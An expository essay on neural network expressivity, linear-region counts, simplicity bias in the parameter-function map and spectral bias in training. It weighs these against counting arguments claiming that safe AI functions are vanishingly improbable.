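A counting argument that Claude Shannon applied to switching circuits in 1949 bounds the share of Boolean functions that a network of a given size can compute. Meagreness gives no such bound. If a model's weights take up B bits in total, they have at most 2^B settings, so the model can compute at most 2^B functions. There are 2^(2^n) Boolean functions of n inputs, so the model can compute at most a fraction 2^(B − 2^n) of them. Once 2^n exceeds B, this fraction is less than 1, so there are some functions the model cannot compute.

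A model with 10^12 weights of 16 bits each has 1.6 × 10^13 bits, so it can compute at most 2^(1.6 × 10^13) different functions. Forty-four yes/no inputs, which hold less information than six characters of ordinary text, have 2^44, or about 1.76 × 10^13, possible combinations. There are therefore about 2^(1.76 × 10^13) Boolean functions of 44 inputs, and the model can compute at most about one in 2^(1.59 × 10^12) of them, a number with about 480 billion digits. Doubling the number of weights raises the number of inputs at which the model falls this far short by only one.

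The count is consistent with the finding that a small network can express almost every Boolean function of seven inputs. That network has two hidden layers of 40 units, and its 2,001 weights and constants take up about 64,000 bits at 32 bits each. Telling all the seven-input functions apart takes only 128 bits. With 17 inputs, the weights and constants of the same design would take up about 77,000 bits, but telling all the functions apart would take 131,072.

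Even if a network of fixed size may get up to a quarter of the inputs wrong, it can't reach most functions once there are enough variables. Of the Boolean functions on N possible inputs, at most 2^(0.812N) agree with a given function on at least three quarters of the inputs. With 47 yes/no variables, N is about 1.41 × 10^14. The trillion-weight model's functions, together with all functions that close to any of them, number at most 2^(1.30 × 10^14), out of 2^(1.41 × 10^14). So for almost every Boolean function of 47 variables, every setting of the model's weights gets more than a quarter of the inputs wrong.

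The same reasoning gives a first, weak form of simplicity. Anyone with the weights and the network's code can reproduce its function, so the function's Kolmogorov complexity is at most about 1.6 × 10^13 bits plus the length of the code. Black-and-white images of 7 by 7 pixels have 49 yes/no inputs, and almost every Boolean function on them has a complexity close to 2^49, or 5.6 × 10^14 bits. So every function the network can compute on these images is at least 30 times simpler than a typical one.

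### How many pieces a ReLU network could have

ReLU networks allow a finer comparison between what a network could compute with ideal weights and what it computes with realistic ones. A ReLU network divides its input space into pieces, called linear regions, and computes a linear function on each. More regions allow a more intricate function, so researchers often use the number of regions to measure its complexity.

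Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Expressivity Saturation*, prove an upper limit on the number of linear pieces a network can have along any straight line through the input space. Within a piece where the previous layer's outputs are linear, each unit's total input is also linear, so it crosses zero at most once. A layer of n units can therefore cut each existing piece into at most n + 1. The limit is 33³ = 35,937 pieces for three layers of 32 units and 97 for a single layer of 96 units.

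Some deep networks do achieve exponential growth. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) describes a construction by Matus Telgarsky that produces a sawtooth with 2^n teeth from 3n + 4 units, so 64 units produce more than a million teeth. The network repeatedly folds the input interval in half, doubling the number of teeth each time. But when Hanin and Rolnick added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the weights and constants, most of the pattern disappeared.

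### How many pieces they have in practice

Hanin and Rolnick proved that, in networks with random weights, the average number of regions along a line segment grows only in proportion to the number of units. A unit adds a kink wherever its total input crosses zero. To add many kinks, that input would have to cross zero many times, which is unlikely when the weights are random and of ordinary size. So each unit adds roughly a constant number of regions, however deep in the network it is.

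They then trained fully connected networks on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and counted the regions exactly along 100 lines in each of six runs. The networks started with about one region per unit. The count dipped early in training and then recovered, staying within a small factor of its starting value over 20 passes through the data. All the networks reached a test accuracy between 95 and 98 per cent.

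Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, tested whether the networks had few regions only because digits are easy to classify. They trained networks to memorise random yes/no labels for random points in a plane. The networks had three layers of 32 units, for which they predicted 96²/2 = 4,608 regions at the start of training. The count rose as the networks memorised more points, but only by a small factor, and training failed with the largest number of points. Since 32 lines can cut a plane into at most 529 parts, this architecture can have no more than 529³, or about 148 million, regions.

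The theorem behind the prediction bounds the average number of regions per unit of volume by (T × units)^d/d!, where d is the number of inputs and T is a constant. The bound doesn't depend on depth, but T depends on the sizes of the gradients and on how concentrated the units' constants are, and Hanin and Rolnick did not prove that these don't grow large during training. Because d is an exponent, a network with hundreds of inputs may have an enormous number of regions in its whole input space, even if it has few along any line.

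*Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* (2026) reports that the number of regions grows exponentially with both depth and width, which seems to conflict with a power law in width. The networks had two to five inputs, up to four hidden layers, and widths of 4, 8 and 16. A power law would multiply the count by a roughly constant factor each time the width doubled, so it is hard to tell it from exponential growth using only these three widths.

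Training can move the count far from where it started. Qi and colleagues trained networks with the same three layers of 32 units on random labels and counted every region inside a square. The count began at about 1,151. Training on 500 points raised it to 4,341, while training on 10,000 points lowered it to about 41. With 10,000 points, the network never formed a useful boundary between the two labels, so the low count reflects a failure to learn.

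Qi and colleagues also measured how much of the theoretical capacity training can use. They built one-dimensional targets out of straight pieces and looked for the smallest three-layer network that learned each target to within 0.02 everywhere. For a target with 16 pieces, the ceiling on pieces implies a minimum of five units, but the smallest network that learned it had 144. For 24 pieces the minimum is six units, but none of their networks, which had up to 192, learned the target. Better training methods might narrow this large gap.

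The number of linear regions in a trained network depends on the training objective as well as the architecture. Muthivhi and van Zyl (2026), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks*, trained the same encoder in seven ways and counted the regions in a flat slice of input space through three images. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images, an ordinary classifier ended with 78,178 regions and 80.1 per cent accuracy. SimCLR, which learns without labels by matching altered copies of an image, ended with 8,080 regions and 75.7 per cent accuracy. On MNIST, one of the supervised methods more than doubled its count within ten passes through the data. So the number of regions at random initialisation is only a rough guide to the number after training.

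### Complexity near the data

A total count of linear regions treats those far from any realistic input the same as those next to the training examples. Patel and Montúfar (2024), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, define local complexity to focus on regions near the data. They add a little random noise to the units' constants and calculate the expected area of region boundaries per unit volume in a small ball around an input. Local complexity is the average of this density over the data distribution.

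Patel and Montúfar trained a four-layer network on 1,000 MNIST images and found that local complexity and the average slope of the network's function near the data both dropped late in training, while the network became more resistant to adversarial examples. They prove that low local complexity limits the average slope, up to some small terms and a factor for how strongly later layers can magnify a change. They also prove that small weights limit local complexity, which fits their finding that local complexity usually falls under stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

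This is some evidence that training can make a network simpler where it has data. But the relationships were less clear in other experiments, and Patel and Montúfar leave the training dynamics as an open problem. Local complexity is also an average over the data distribution, so a network with a low value can still behave very irregularly away from the data.

The region counts matter for Yao's claim that almost every input to a large ReLU network is a potential failure point, because Yao's proof sketch relies on the number of regions growing exponentially with the number of units. Such growth is possible but far from what researchers find along lines and planes. A weaker premise, that boundaries crowd together as networks grow, does hold in Hanin and Rolnick's MNIST networks, where the average distance from an input to the nearest boundary stayed between about 0.4/n and 1.5/n for a network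 with n units. But being near a boundary does not in itself make an input a failure point.

### Failures within reach

Being simpler than a typical function does not protect a network from any particular failure. A network that outputs "yes" for every input has one linear region and a very short description, but it is wrong on half the inputs of a balanced task. The networks that collapsed to about 41 regions were also the ones that failed to learn their labels.

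A function of low complexity can also have rare failures. Suppose a network with one hidden layer takes 44 yes/no values as input and answers every input correctly. For any one input, we can add a ReLU unit with a weight of 1 on each value that is yes in that input and −1 on each value that is no. If the input has k yeses and the unit's constant term is −(k − 1), the unit outputs 1 on that input and 0 on every other. A large enough output weight of the right sign then reverses the network's answer on that input alone.

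Making the correct network wrong on a single input takes 46 extra numbers, or 736 bits at 16 bits each. There are 2^44 possible inputs, so the network has about 17.6 trillion variants that each make exactly one mistake and are barely more complex. If one of those mistakes would be catastrophic, a general limit on complexity will hardly ever be tight enough to rule out that variant while still allowing the correct network.

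A network's limited reach can cause errors. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) divide a trained model's shortfall into approximation error, because the network may be unable to compute the best function; estimation error, because its data are finite; and optimisation error, because training is an imperfect search. They argue that all three are nonzero in practice, so a trained model almost surely falls short of its objective. This is plausible for a task like labelling photographs, but approximation error is zero whenever the network can compute the best function, as in a task where the answer is the first input. Their argument also sets no minimum size for the shortfall, so it supports the claim that trained models are imperfect much better than the claim that they will fail disastrously.

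A defender of the genericity argument can therefore restrict it to reachable functions and claim that almost all of those that fit the training data fail somewhere. Neither meagreness nor Shannon's count refutes this version. Its strength depends on how probable each of those functions is, which can't be determined by counting them.

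## The bias of the map from parameters to functions

In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao also argues from counting alone. If exactly one Boolean function of n inputs is perfectly safe, such as the one that always answers "no", then 1 in 2^(2^n) functions is safe. That is 1 in 65,536 for four inputs and about 1 in 10^308 for ten.

This share would be the chance of getting the safe function if every function were equally likely to be picked. But a network starts from random weights, so the safe function can be far more probable than that if many more weight settings produce it than produce most other functions.

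### Random weights in a perceptron

*Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (Mingard, Skalse and colleagues, 2019) starts with the perceptron, the simplest network, which has no hidden layers. The first version it studies has n inputs, each 1 for yes or 0 for no, and answers "yes" if their weighted sum is above zero, with no constant term added. The paper assumes that each weight is as likely to be positive as negative, whatever the sizes of the weights, as with a Gaussian distribution centred on zero. It then proves that the number of input combinations that get a "yes" is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 2^n − 1, so each number has probability 2^(−n).

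The case n = 2 is easy to check by hand. The total is 0 for the input 00, w₁ for 10, w₂ for 01 and w₁ + w₂ for 11. The input 00 therefore always gets a "no", and the rest depends on the signs:

- If both weights are negative, no input gets a "yes".
- If the larger weight (ignoring signs) is negative and the smaller is positive, one input does.
- If the larger is positive and the smaller is negative, two inputs do.
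- If both are positive, three inputs do.

These four cases are equally likely, and the first is Yao's safe function. Its probability is therefore 1/4, although it is only one of the 16 functions of two inputs.

The general proof likewise fixes the sizes of the weights and shows that each of the 2^n choices of signs gives a different number of yeses. One way to see this is to swap 0 and 1 for every input that has a negative weight. The perceptron then answers "yes" when the sizes of the weights on the inputs labelled 1 add up to more than the sizes of all the negative weights. So the number of yeses is the number of subsets of the weights whose total size is larger than that of the negative subset. Two subsets almost never have the same total, so each choice of the negative subset gives a different number.

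For n = 7, the function that always outputs "no" has probability 1/128, but it makes up only 1/2^128 of all functions. Yao's count therefore underestimates its probability by a factor of 2^121, or about 2.7 × 10^36.

Part of this gap arises because a perceptron can compute only six of the 16 functions for n = 2, and at most 2^49 of the 2^128 for n = 7. This doesn't explain the whole gap, because if the six functions were equally likely, each would have probability 1/6, which is still below 1/4. Hidden layers don't restore Yao's figure either. Mingard and colleagues proved that adding hidden ReLU layers never pushes the probability of the all-"no" function below 2^(−n). In their simulations with seven inputs and hidden layers of 64 units, this probability rose towards one half as they added layers or made the constant terms larger.

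The result depends on how the inputs are coded. If 1 and −1 stand for yes and no, flipping the sign of every input flips the sign of their weighted sum. A perceptron without a constant term then answers "yes" to exactly half of the inputs, so it cannot compute the all-"no" function. Mingard and colleagues found that this exception fades quickly as the network gets more layers.

The bias favours the all-"no" function because it gives every input the same answer, whether or not that answer is safe. In a deep ReLU network with random weights, the function that always answers "yes" is about as likely. If "yes" launches a missile, the bias towards constant functions also makes a catastrophic function far more probable than it would be if all functions were equally likely.

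A defender of Yao's argument can also reply that a system that always says "no" is useless. A function that is both safe and useful has to say "yes" in the right places, so it is more complex and may lose most or all of this advantage. The strength of this reply depends on how quickly a function's probability falls as its complexity rises.

### An upper bound on probability

Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, derived a bound that applies to many kinds of map, from the folding of RNA molecules to a model of financial trading. For a network, the input to the map is a setting of the weights and the output is a whole function f. The bound is

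P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) − b), approximately,

where P(f) is the probability that random weights give f, K(f) is its complexity, and a and b are constants that depend on the map but not on f. If a = 1, each extra bit of complexity halves the highest probability that a function can have.

The derivation uses a standard idea from data compression. Anyone who knows the map can, in principle, run it on every input and list every output with its probability. They can then give shorter codewords to more probable outputs, so that an output with probability P gets a codeword of about 1 + log₂(1/P) bits. An output with probability 1/1,024, for example, gets about 11 bits. The codeword and a description of the map are together enough to reconstruct the output, so a probable output cannot have a high Kolmogorov complexity unless the map itself has a long description.

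This explains the most important of the five conditions that Dingle and colleagues set:

1. The description of the map is short compared with that of a typical output.
2. The map has many more inputs than outputs, so that some outputs can come from many inputs.
3. There are many possible outputs.
4. The map is nonlinear.
5. The map does not mainly produce pseudorandom outputs, which look complex but have short descriptions, like the digits of π.

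Valle Pérez and colleagues argue that the parameter-function map meets these conditions. A short program can read a list of weights, put them into the network and evaluate it on every input. The program's length grows only with the logarithm of n, whereas the truth table of a typical function takes 2^n bits. They consider the fifth condition the least understood, and their case for it relies partly on never having found a function that was both probable and complex.

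The bias towards simplicity can disappear when the first condition fails. Dingle and colleagues filled a 32 × 32 matrix with random entries of 1 and −1, multiplied it by random strings of 32 bits and recorded which entries of the result were negative. Fewer than 0.1 per cent of the outputs accounted for more than half of the inputs, so the map was strongly biased. But the probable outputs were no simpler than the others, because the 1,024 random entries of the matrix determined which outputs were probable. When they used matrices whose rows were all shifted copies of the first row, the bias towards simplicity appeared only if the first row was very simple.

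Because K is uncomputable, experimenters usually replace it with Lempel–Ziv complexity. For a function of seven inputs, they write the outputs as a string of 128 bits and scan it for patterns that have not appeared before. The complexity is the number of distinct patterns, averaged over forward and backward scans, times 7 (log₂ 128). The two constant strings have a complexity of 7 by definition.

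The bound is only an upper bound, so a simple function can still be improbable. A perceptron with two inputs and no constant term can't compute "exactly one of the two" or "always yes", so these very simple functions have probability zero. Many maps have outputs like these. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* shows that outputs with probabilities far below the bound come from unusually simple inputs. Since most inputs are complex, such outputs can have only a small total probability. A random input therefore usually gives an output whose probability is near the bound, at least on a logarithmic scale, even though most outputs may be far below it.

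The bound also doesn't prove that a map is biased. If all 2^128 functions of seven inputs were equally likely, each would have probability 2^(−128), which is low enough to satisfy the bound even for the most complex functions. The derivation shows that if some functions are much more probable than average, those functions are simple. The theorem about perceptrons proves a bias directly, but for larger networks most of the evidence comes from experiments. *Multiclass classification utilising an estimated algorithmic probability prior* (2022) notes that there is no full account of which systems have a simplicity bias.

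The bound gives a rough answer to the reply about useful functions. Suppose that ten of the 128 inputs are dangerous, and that a system must answer "no" to those ten and "yes" to the others. There are about 2.3 × 10^14 ways to choose ten inputs from 128, so if the ten follow no pattern, specifying them takes about 48 bits. With a = 1 and b = 0, the probability of this function is at most about 2^(−48). This is far below 1/128, but it could still be 2^80 times the function's share of all possible functions, which is 2^(−128). If the dangerous inputs are instead the 16 that begin with three yeses, a short rule describes them and the function could be much more probable.

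The reply is therefore strongest if safe behaviour has no short description. Yao claims this elsewhere in *The Alignment Trap*, describing real-world safety as a large collection of independent, arbitrary rules, such as laws and cultural taboos, which cannot be compressed. If so, a bias towards simplicity would work against safety, though Yao doesn't estimate how many bits the rules contain.

### Measurements on random networks

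Valle Pérez and colleagues measured the bias in their network with seven inputs and two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units. They drew up to 10^10 random settings of the weights and counted how often each function appeared. It made very little difference whether they drew the weights from a Gaussian or a uniform distribution.

The frequencies of the functions closely followed Zipf's law, in which the function of rank r, counting from the most frequent, has a probability proportional to 1/r. For 2^128 functions, this law implies that the most frequent has a probability of about 1.1 per cent and that the probabilities range over about 39 powers of ten. The top 2^64 functions would have about half of the total probability, although they make up only one in 1.8 × 10^19 of all functions.

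The lower end of this range is an extrapolation, because a probability of 10^(−30) is too small to measure with a sample of 10^10. The evidence that the frequent functions are simple is much stronger. In a sample of 10^8 parameter settings, every high-probability function had a low Lempel–Ziv complexity. Probability also fell as other measures of complexity rose, including the length of the shortest Boolean formula for the function and the sensitivity of its output to changes in the input.

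Listing every function is impossible for larger networks, so Valle Pérez and colleagues studied how random networks label a fixed set of images. They took 1,000 images from CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs, and sampled 250 random parameter settings of a four-layer convolutional network. For each resulting labelling, they estimated its probability and its critical sample ratio, which is the share of images with a nearby input that the network labels differently. More probable labellings had lower ratios, and the correlation was strong. This suggests that the bias extends to more realistic networks, though only for behaviour on and near those images.

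These experiments don't show whether the bias is strong enough to outweigh the larger number of complex functions. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, so a network may be more likely to compute any given simple function than any given complex one, and still almost always compute a complex one. If P(f) is proportional to 2^(−K), every level of complexity is about equally likely. If P(f) is proportional to 2^(−0.9K), the total probability at each level grows as 2^(0.1K), so it is about 7,000 times as large at K = 128 as at K = 0.

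Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, tested this using networks whose strength of bias they could adjust. The networks had seven inputs, ten layers of 40 units and the tanh activation, which maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. The researchers drew 10^8 settings of the weights from Gaussian distributions with standard deviations from 1 to 8. At a standard deviation of 1, all levels of Lempel–Ziv complexity were about equally likely, as they would be if P(f) were proportional to 2^(−K). A random network of this kind therefore often computes a simple function, even though almost all functions are complex.

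Large weights put a tanh network into the chaotic regime, where small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer until the outputs are almost unrelated. The bias toward simple functions is weaker in this regime. Mingard and colleagues estimated that when the weights had a standard deviation of 8, the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as probable as the average function. But the average probability is only 3 × 10^(−39), so each of the simplest functions had a probability of about 3 × 10^(−14), and the networks computed complex functions almost every time. They found the same shift in ten-layer tanh networks applied to 1,000 images of handwritten digits, where raising the standard deviation from 1 to 2 made complex labellings much more probable. In ReLU networks with Boolean inputs, the size of the weights barely affected the bias.

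The difference between these two regimes matters when a network has to fit data. Suppose we draw random networks and keep only those that get every training example right. The remaining functions keep the same relative probabilities. A function that is wrong on a quarter of all inputs has a chance of about 0.75^64, or one in 100 million, of fitting 64 independently drawn examples. So 64 examples are enough to remove most of the correct function's seriously inaccurate competitors if the correct function starts with a probability of 1 in 10,000, but far too few if it starts with a probability of 2^(−128).

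A function that is wrong on only one of the 128 inputs is much harder to rule out. It has a 61 per cent chance of fitting all 64 examples, so if it is about as simple as the correct function, it will often remain a plausible outcome. The bias can therefore make a large error rate very unlikely while giving little assurance against a single catastrophic error. These calculations concern random networks that fit the data, and they don't show whether gradient descent selects functions in the same proportions.

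### Volume in the space of weights

The probability of a function is the volume of the weight settings that compute it, weighted by the distribution from which the weights are drawn. For the perceptron with two inputs, we can draw these settings on a plane, with w₁ on one axis and w₂ on the other. The plane splits into six wedges, one for each function the perceptron can compute. The all-"no" function and "either or both" take up 90 degrees each. The other four functions, such as "the first but not the second", take up 45 degrees each. With Gaussian weights, the probability of each function is its angle divided by 360.

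In a perceptron with more inputs, the weights that produce a given function form a cone bounded by linear conditions. Mingard and colleagues found that complex functions generally require more of these conditions, which tends to make their cones narrower. Cones can also differ in size between functions that output "yes" equally often. Among the functions of seven binary inputs that output "yes" for exactly 64 of the 128 input combinations, the seven most probable are those that copy one of the inputs.

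Networks with hidden layers have further redundancy. If a unit's output weight is zero, its input weights can take any values without affecting the function. When a function needs only a few units, the others can have output weights of zero and any input weights, so a larger volume of parameter settings computes the function, at least approximately. Directions in which the weights can move without changing the function are called flat directions.

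Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory measures how quickly this volume shrinks as the required accuracy rises. For example, a network with two weights in series, f(x) = abx, has a loss of a²b² if the correct output is always 0 and the average of x² is 1. This loss is zero whenever either weight is zero, and about 5.6 per cent of settings with both weights between −1 and 1 bring it below 0.0001. A loss of a² + b², by contrast, is zero only when both weights are zero, and just 0.008 per cent of the same settings bring it below 0.0001.

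Reducing the permitted loss a hundredfold shrinks the first volume by a factor of about seven and the second by a factor of 100. In general, the volume of settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum is roughly proportional to ε^λ, apart from logarithmic factors. The exponent λ is called the learning coefficient, and it is 1/2 for the first loss and 1 for the second. The local learning coefficient is the same exponent near one particular solution. If d weights all affect the loss independently near a minimum, the coefficient is d/2. Flat directions make it smaller, so solutions that have them fill much more of the space when ε is small.

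This gives a precise sense in which some solutions take up more volume than others, but the local learning coefficient is not Kolmogorov complexity. It also depends on the data used to calculate the loss. A change to the weights that preserves every output on those data may alter outputs on other inputs, so a solution with a very low coefficient can still behave badly on unfamiliar inputs.

The limit of very wide networks gives another explanation for the bias. The output of a wide network with random weights is a sum of many small random contributions, so by the central limit theorem it is approximately Gaussian. As the layers get wider, the outputs on any finite set of inputs approach a joint Gaussian distribution, and the random function the network computes approaches what is called a Gaussian process. Its kernel, which depends on the architecture, gives the correlation between the outputs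 on any two inputs.

Under the usual kernels, similar inputs have highly correlated outputs. If the correlation is ρ, the two outputs have the same sign with probability 1 − arccos(ρ)/π. This is 50 per cent for ρ = 0, 86 per cent for ρ = 0.9 and 95 per cent for ρ = 0.99. A uniformly random Boolean function gives two inputs the same answer half the time, however similar they are. A wide random network is therefore much more likely to compute a function that changes little between similar inputs. Each extra ReLU layer brings the correlations closer to 1, which is why very deep ReLU networks tend to become constant. In the chaotic regime, extra layers lower the correlations instead.

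The approximation seems to hold well for real networks, which have finite widths. Valle Pérez and colleagues took ten images of handwritten digits and sampled 10^7 parameter settings for a network with two hidden layers of 784 units. The frequencies of the possible labellings closely matched those from the corresponding Gaussian process. This was a very small test, however, since ten images have only 1,024 possible labellings.

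### Flat directions and Yao's argument from Fisher information

Flat directions bear on another of Yao's arguments. In *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators*, Yao uses the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much a network's output distribution changes when its weights change slightly. Each eigenvalue gives the sensitivity to changes in one direction in weight space. Yao says that in high-performing networks the largest eigenvalue is typically 10^6 to 10^8 times the smallest, and that most are close to zero. Yao argues that complex tasks force networks into this "pathological" state, and that it guarantees catastrophic instability.

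A small eigenvalue means that moving the weights along its eigenvector barely changes the outputs, which is the opposite of Yao's claim that the small eigenvalues create instability. In the network f(x) = abx with a = 0 and b = 1, changing b has no effect on the output, so one eigenvalue is zero. Changing a does affect the output, so the other eigenvalue is positive and the ratio of the larger to the smaller is infinite. Yet this network outputs 0 for every input, so changing the input cannot change the output.

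The ratio also doesn't measure how sensitive the network is overall. A network with eigenvalues of 1 and 10^(−8) has a ratio of 10^8, while one with two eigenvalues of 100 has a ratio of 1. But for a small weight change of a given size, the largest possible change in the output distribution is about 100 times as great in the second network. Yao has a stronger point about large eigenvalues, which do show that a network is sensitive to certain changes in its weights. However, a deployed network's weights are normally fixed, and an adversarial example changes the input, so Yao would need a further argument to infer sensitivity to inputs from sensitivity to weights.

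Yao's other evidence of instability is that the natural gradient becomes "explosive". Natural gradient descent is a training method that multiplies the ordinary gradient by the inverse of the Fisher matrix, so it takes long steps in directions with small eigenvalues, because moving in those directions has little effect on the outputs. This is only approximately true, and steps long enough to break the approximation can cause trouble, but ordinary SGD doesn't invert the Fisher matrix.

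The claim that complex tasks cause the skew is doubtful too. Yao cites a 2019 paper by Karakida, Akaho and Amari for the uneven eigenvalues, but they derived them for wide networks with random weights. If the skew exists before training, task complexity isn't needed to explain it. The many small eigenvalues fit better with the redundancy that gives some functions large volumes than with task complexity.

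A weaker argument from small eigenvalues may still work. The Fisher matrix depends on the data used to compute it, so a small eigenvalue shows only that the outputs on those data hardly change when the parameters move along its eigenvector. If the outputs on other inputs do change, the data leave the learned function underspecified, which is a problem for safety. But it doesn't follow that all or most of the functions that fit the data are unstable.

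### Simple for the network

One objection is that the simplicity bound is nearly trivial. For any probability distribution, one can assign short codewords to the probable outputs, so anyone who already knows the map can always describe probable functions briefly. "Simple" would then mean little more than "probable for this network", and the bound would explain nothing.

The main reply is that if the map itself has a short description, the probable functions also have short descriptions in an ordinary programming language, which was not designed with networks in mind. The random matrix does not meet this condition, so the bound has some content. Lempel–Ziv complexity and the length of a Boolean formula are also defined without reference to networks, and both correlate with probability in the experiments.

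The reply works better for large functions than for those in the experiments. The truth table of a function of seven inputs has only 128 bits, and a program that evaluates a network is probably longer than that. The theorem therefore guarantees almost nothing for n = 7, and the experimental results there are evidence independent of it. Dingle and colleagues find it surprising that the bound works so well for small systems. With 44 inputs, the truth table is so long that the length of the program hardly matters.

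The objection is partly right, because networks have their own preferences among simple functions. Parity has a short description, but its answer changes whenever a single input bit changes. A wide ReLU network with random weights tends to give similar inputs the same answer, so it is very unlikely to compute the parity of many bits. This is consistent with the upper bound, but it shows that low Kolmogorov complexity is not enough to make a function probable.

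These preferences also depend on the network's design. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney and colleagues (2024) compared the functions that different architectures compute with random weights. They concluded that simplicity bias comes from components such as ReLU activations, residual connections (which add a layer's input to its output) and layer normalisation (which rescales the values within a layer), and is not inherent in neural networks. With other components, a network with random weights can favour more complex functions.

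In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025), Teney and colleagues used training to design activation functions for particular tasks. For image classification, the best ones were almost the same as ReLU and similar standard activations. For some other tasks, including some with tabular data, they found activations that favoured more complex functions and performed better. The simplicity bias therefore results partly from engineers' choices, and it doesn't suit every problem.

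Yao's figure of 2^(−2^n) would be correct only if a network were equally likely to compute every function. Even in the chaotic tanh networks, the simplest functions were 10^25 times as probable as the average function. But a bias strong enough to refute the uniform count may still be too weak to make a useful and safe function likely, or it may favour the wrong functions.

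## The frequency principle

The experiments with random weights describe networks before training. Gradient training has a related bias, called the frequency principle or spectral bias. It fits the slowly varying parts of a target first and the rapidly varying parts much later, if at all. This is relevant to the claim that trained networks have narrow failures scattered throughout their input space, because a function with many narrow spikes varies rapidly.

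### Frequency

For a function of one variable, the frequency of a wave is the number of times it repeats over a given interval. On inputs z from 0 to 1, sin(2πz) has frequency 1 and sin(2π·50z) has frequency 50. In Fourier analysis, a function is written as a sum of such waves, each with its own amplitude. A gentle curve needs only a few slow waves. A spike of height 1 and width 0.01 needs waves up to a frequency of about 100, with amplitudes of at most 0.02, which largely cancel away from the spike.

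The same idea applies to functions of many inputs, such as the pixels of an image. *Frequency Principle* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the frequency of the network's response from that of the image. The response frequency measures how quickly the output changes as the pixel values change, whether or not the image contains fine detail.

### Experiments on training

Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, trained a ReLU network with six layers of 256 units on a sum of ten sine waves, with frequencies from 5 to 50 in steps of 5, sampled at 200 evenly spaced points. During training, they measured how much of each wave the network's output contained, averaging over ten runs. The network fitted the waves from lowest frequency to highest. It did so even when the amplitudes rose from 0.1 for the lowest-frequency wave to 1 for the highest,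 so that the high-frequency waves accounted for most of the initial error.

They also nudged the trained weights in random directions. The fast waves in the output degraded much sooner than the slow ones, which suggests that the weight settings that produce fast waves fill only a small volume of weight space. This fits the evidence that random weights rarely give complex functions.

Xu, Zhang and Xiao (2018), in *Training behavior of deep neural network in frequency domain*, independently found the same order. One of their targets was a stepped version of sin x + 2 sin 3x + 3 sin 5x, in which the highest-frequency wave is also the largest. The order held for tanh and ReLU networks, for depths of one to tens of layers, and for several training algorithms.

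Calculating every frequency is impractical for images, so Xu, Zhang and colleagues used a filter that averaged each image's label with those of nearby images. They treated the average as the low-frequency part of the target and the remainder as the high-frequency part. They split each network's outputs the same way throughout training. The low-frequency error fell much faster than the high-frequency error for a fully connected network on MNIST and for two convolutional networks on CIFAR10, including the 16-layer VGG16.

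In *Spectral Bias in Practice*, Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021) found the bias in modern classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. But changes to training that improved accuracy on CIFAR-10 tended to produce functions with higher frequencies overall, and lower frequencies only near the examples of each class. So a more accurate network is not necessarily smoother everywhere.

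### Why slow waves come first

The theory is simplest for very wide networks. Let f(x) be the network's output at input x, and let rᵢ = f(xᵢ) − yᵢ be its error on training example i. The loss is half the sum of the squared errors. Under gradient flow, each weight changes at a rate equal to minus the slope of the loss in that weight. By the chain rule, the errors then change as

drᵢ/dt = −Σⱼ K(xᵢ, xⱼ) rⱼ

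K(x, x′) is the sum, over all the weights, of the derivative of f(x) with respect to each weight times the derivative of f(x′) with respect to the same weight. It measures how much a training step on one input changes the output at another. K is the neural tangent kernel, which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler identified in 2018. Combette, Pustelnik and Venaille explain in *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (2026) that K stays constant throughout training in the limit of infinite width, if the weights are suitably scaled.

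With K constant, the equation is easy to solve. The values of K on the training inputs form a symmetric matrix. Let v be one of its eigenvectors, with eigenvalue λ, and let c be the component of the errors along v. Then dc/dt = −λc, so

c(t) = c(0) exp(−λt)

Each component of the error shrinks independently at its own rate. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2019) proved in *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning* that training follows this pattern in networks that are wide enough but still finite.

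If the inputs are spread evenly around a circle, K depends only on the angle between two inputs, and its eigenvectors are sine and cosine waves. The eigenvalue for a wave is, up to a constant, the average of the product of K and that wave. K is a broad bump, so a slow wave keeps the same sign over most of it and gives a large average. A fast wave changes sign many times within the bump, so its positive and negative contributions mostly cancel.

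Suppose that λ = 1/k² for a wave of frequency k. Reducing a component of the error to 1 per cent of its initial size then takes time ln(100)/λ, or about 4.6k², which is 4.6 at frequency 1 and 460 at frequency 10. When the error at frequency 1 has fallen to 1 per cent, about 95 per cent of the error at frequency 10 remains.

Another explanation does not need K to be constant. A smooth activation function contains very little high-frequency content, so small changes to the weights mainly alter the slow waves in the output. Xu, Zhang and colleagues considered networks with one hidden layer of tanh units and two waves still to be fitted. They proved that the slower wave contributes more to the gradient for nearly all settings of small weights. *Theory of the Frequency Principle for General Deep Neural Networks* (2019) extends this approach to deep networks.

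The bias during training may also have the same origin as the bias before training. Combette and colleagues studied networks with activations such as tanh, taking first the width and then the depth to infinity. With suitably chosen starting weights, K becomes proportional to the correlation between the network's outputs at two inputs. This correlation also makes a random network likely to give similar inputs the same answer. In this limit, at least, training learns fastest the kinds of function that random weights tend to produce.

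### What determines the rates

The actual eigenvalues only roughly follow 1/k². *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (Basri, Jacobs and colleagues, 2019) gives them for a wide ReLU network with one hidden layer and inputs on a circle. λ is close to 1/(π²k²) at high frequencies but more than twice that at frequency 1. Frequency 10 therefore takes about 217 times as long to learn as frequency 1, while frequency 100 takes about 103 times as long as frequency 10.

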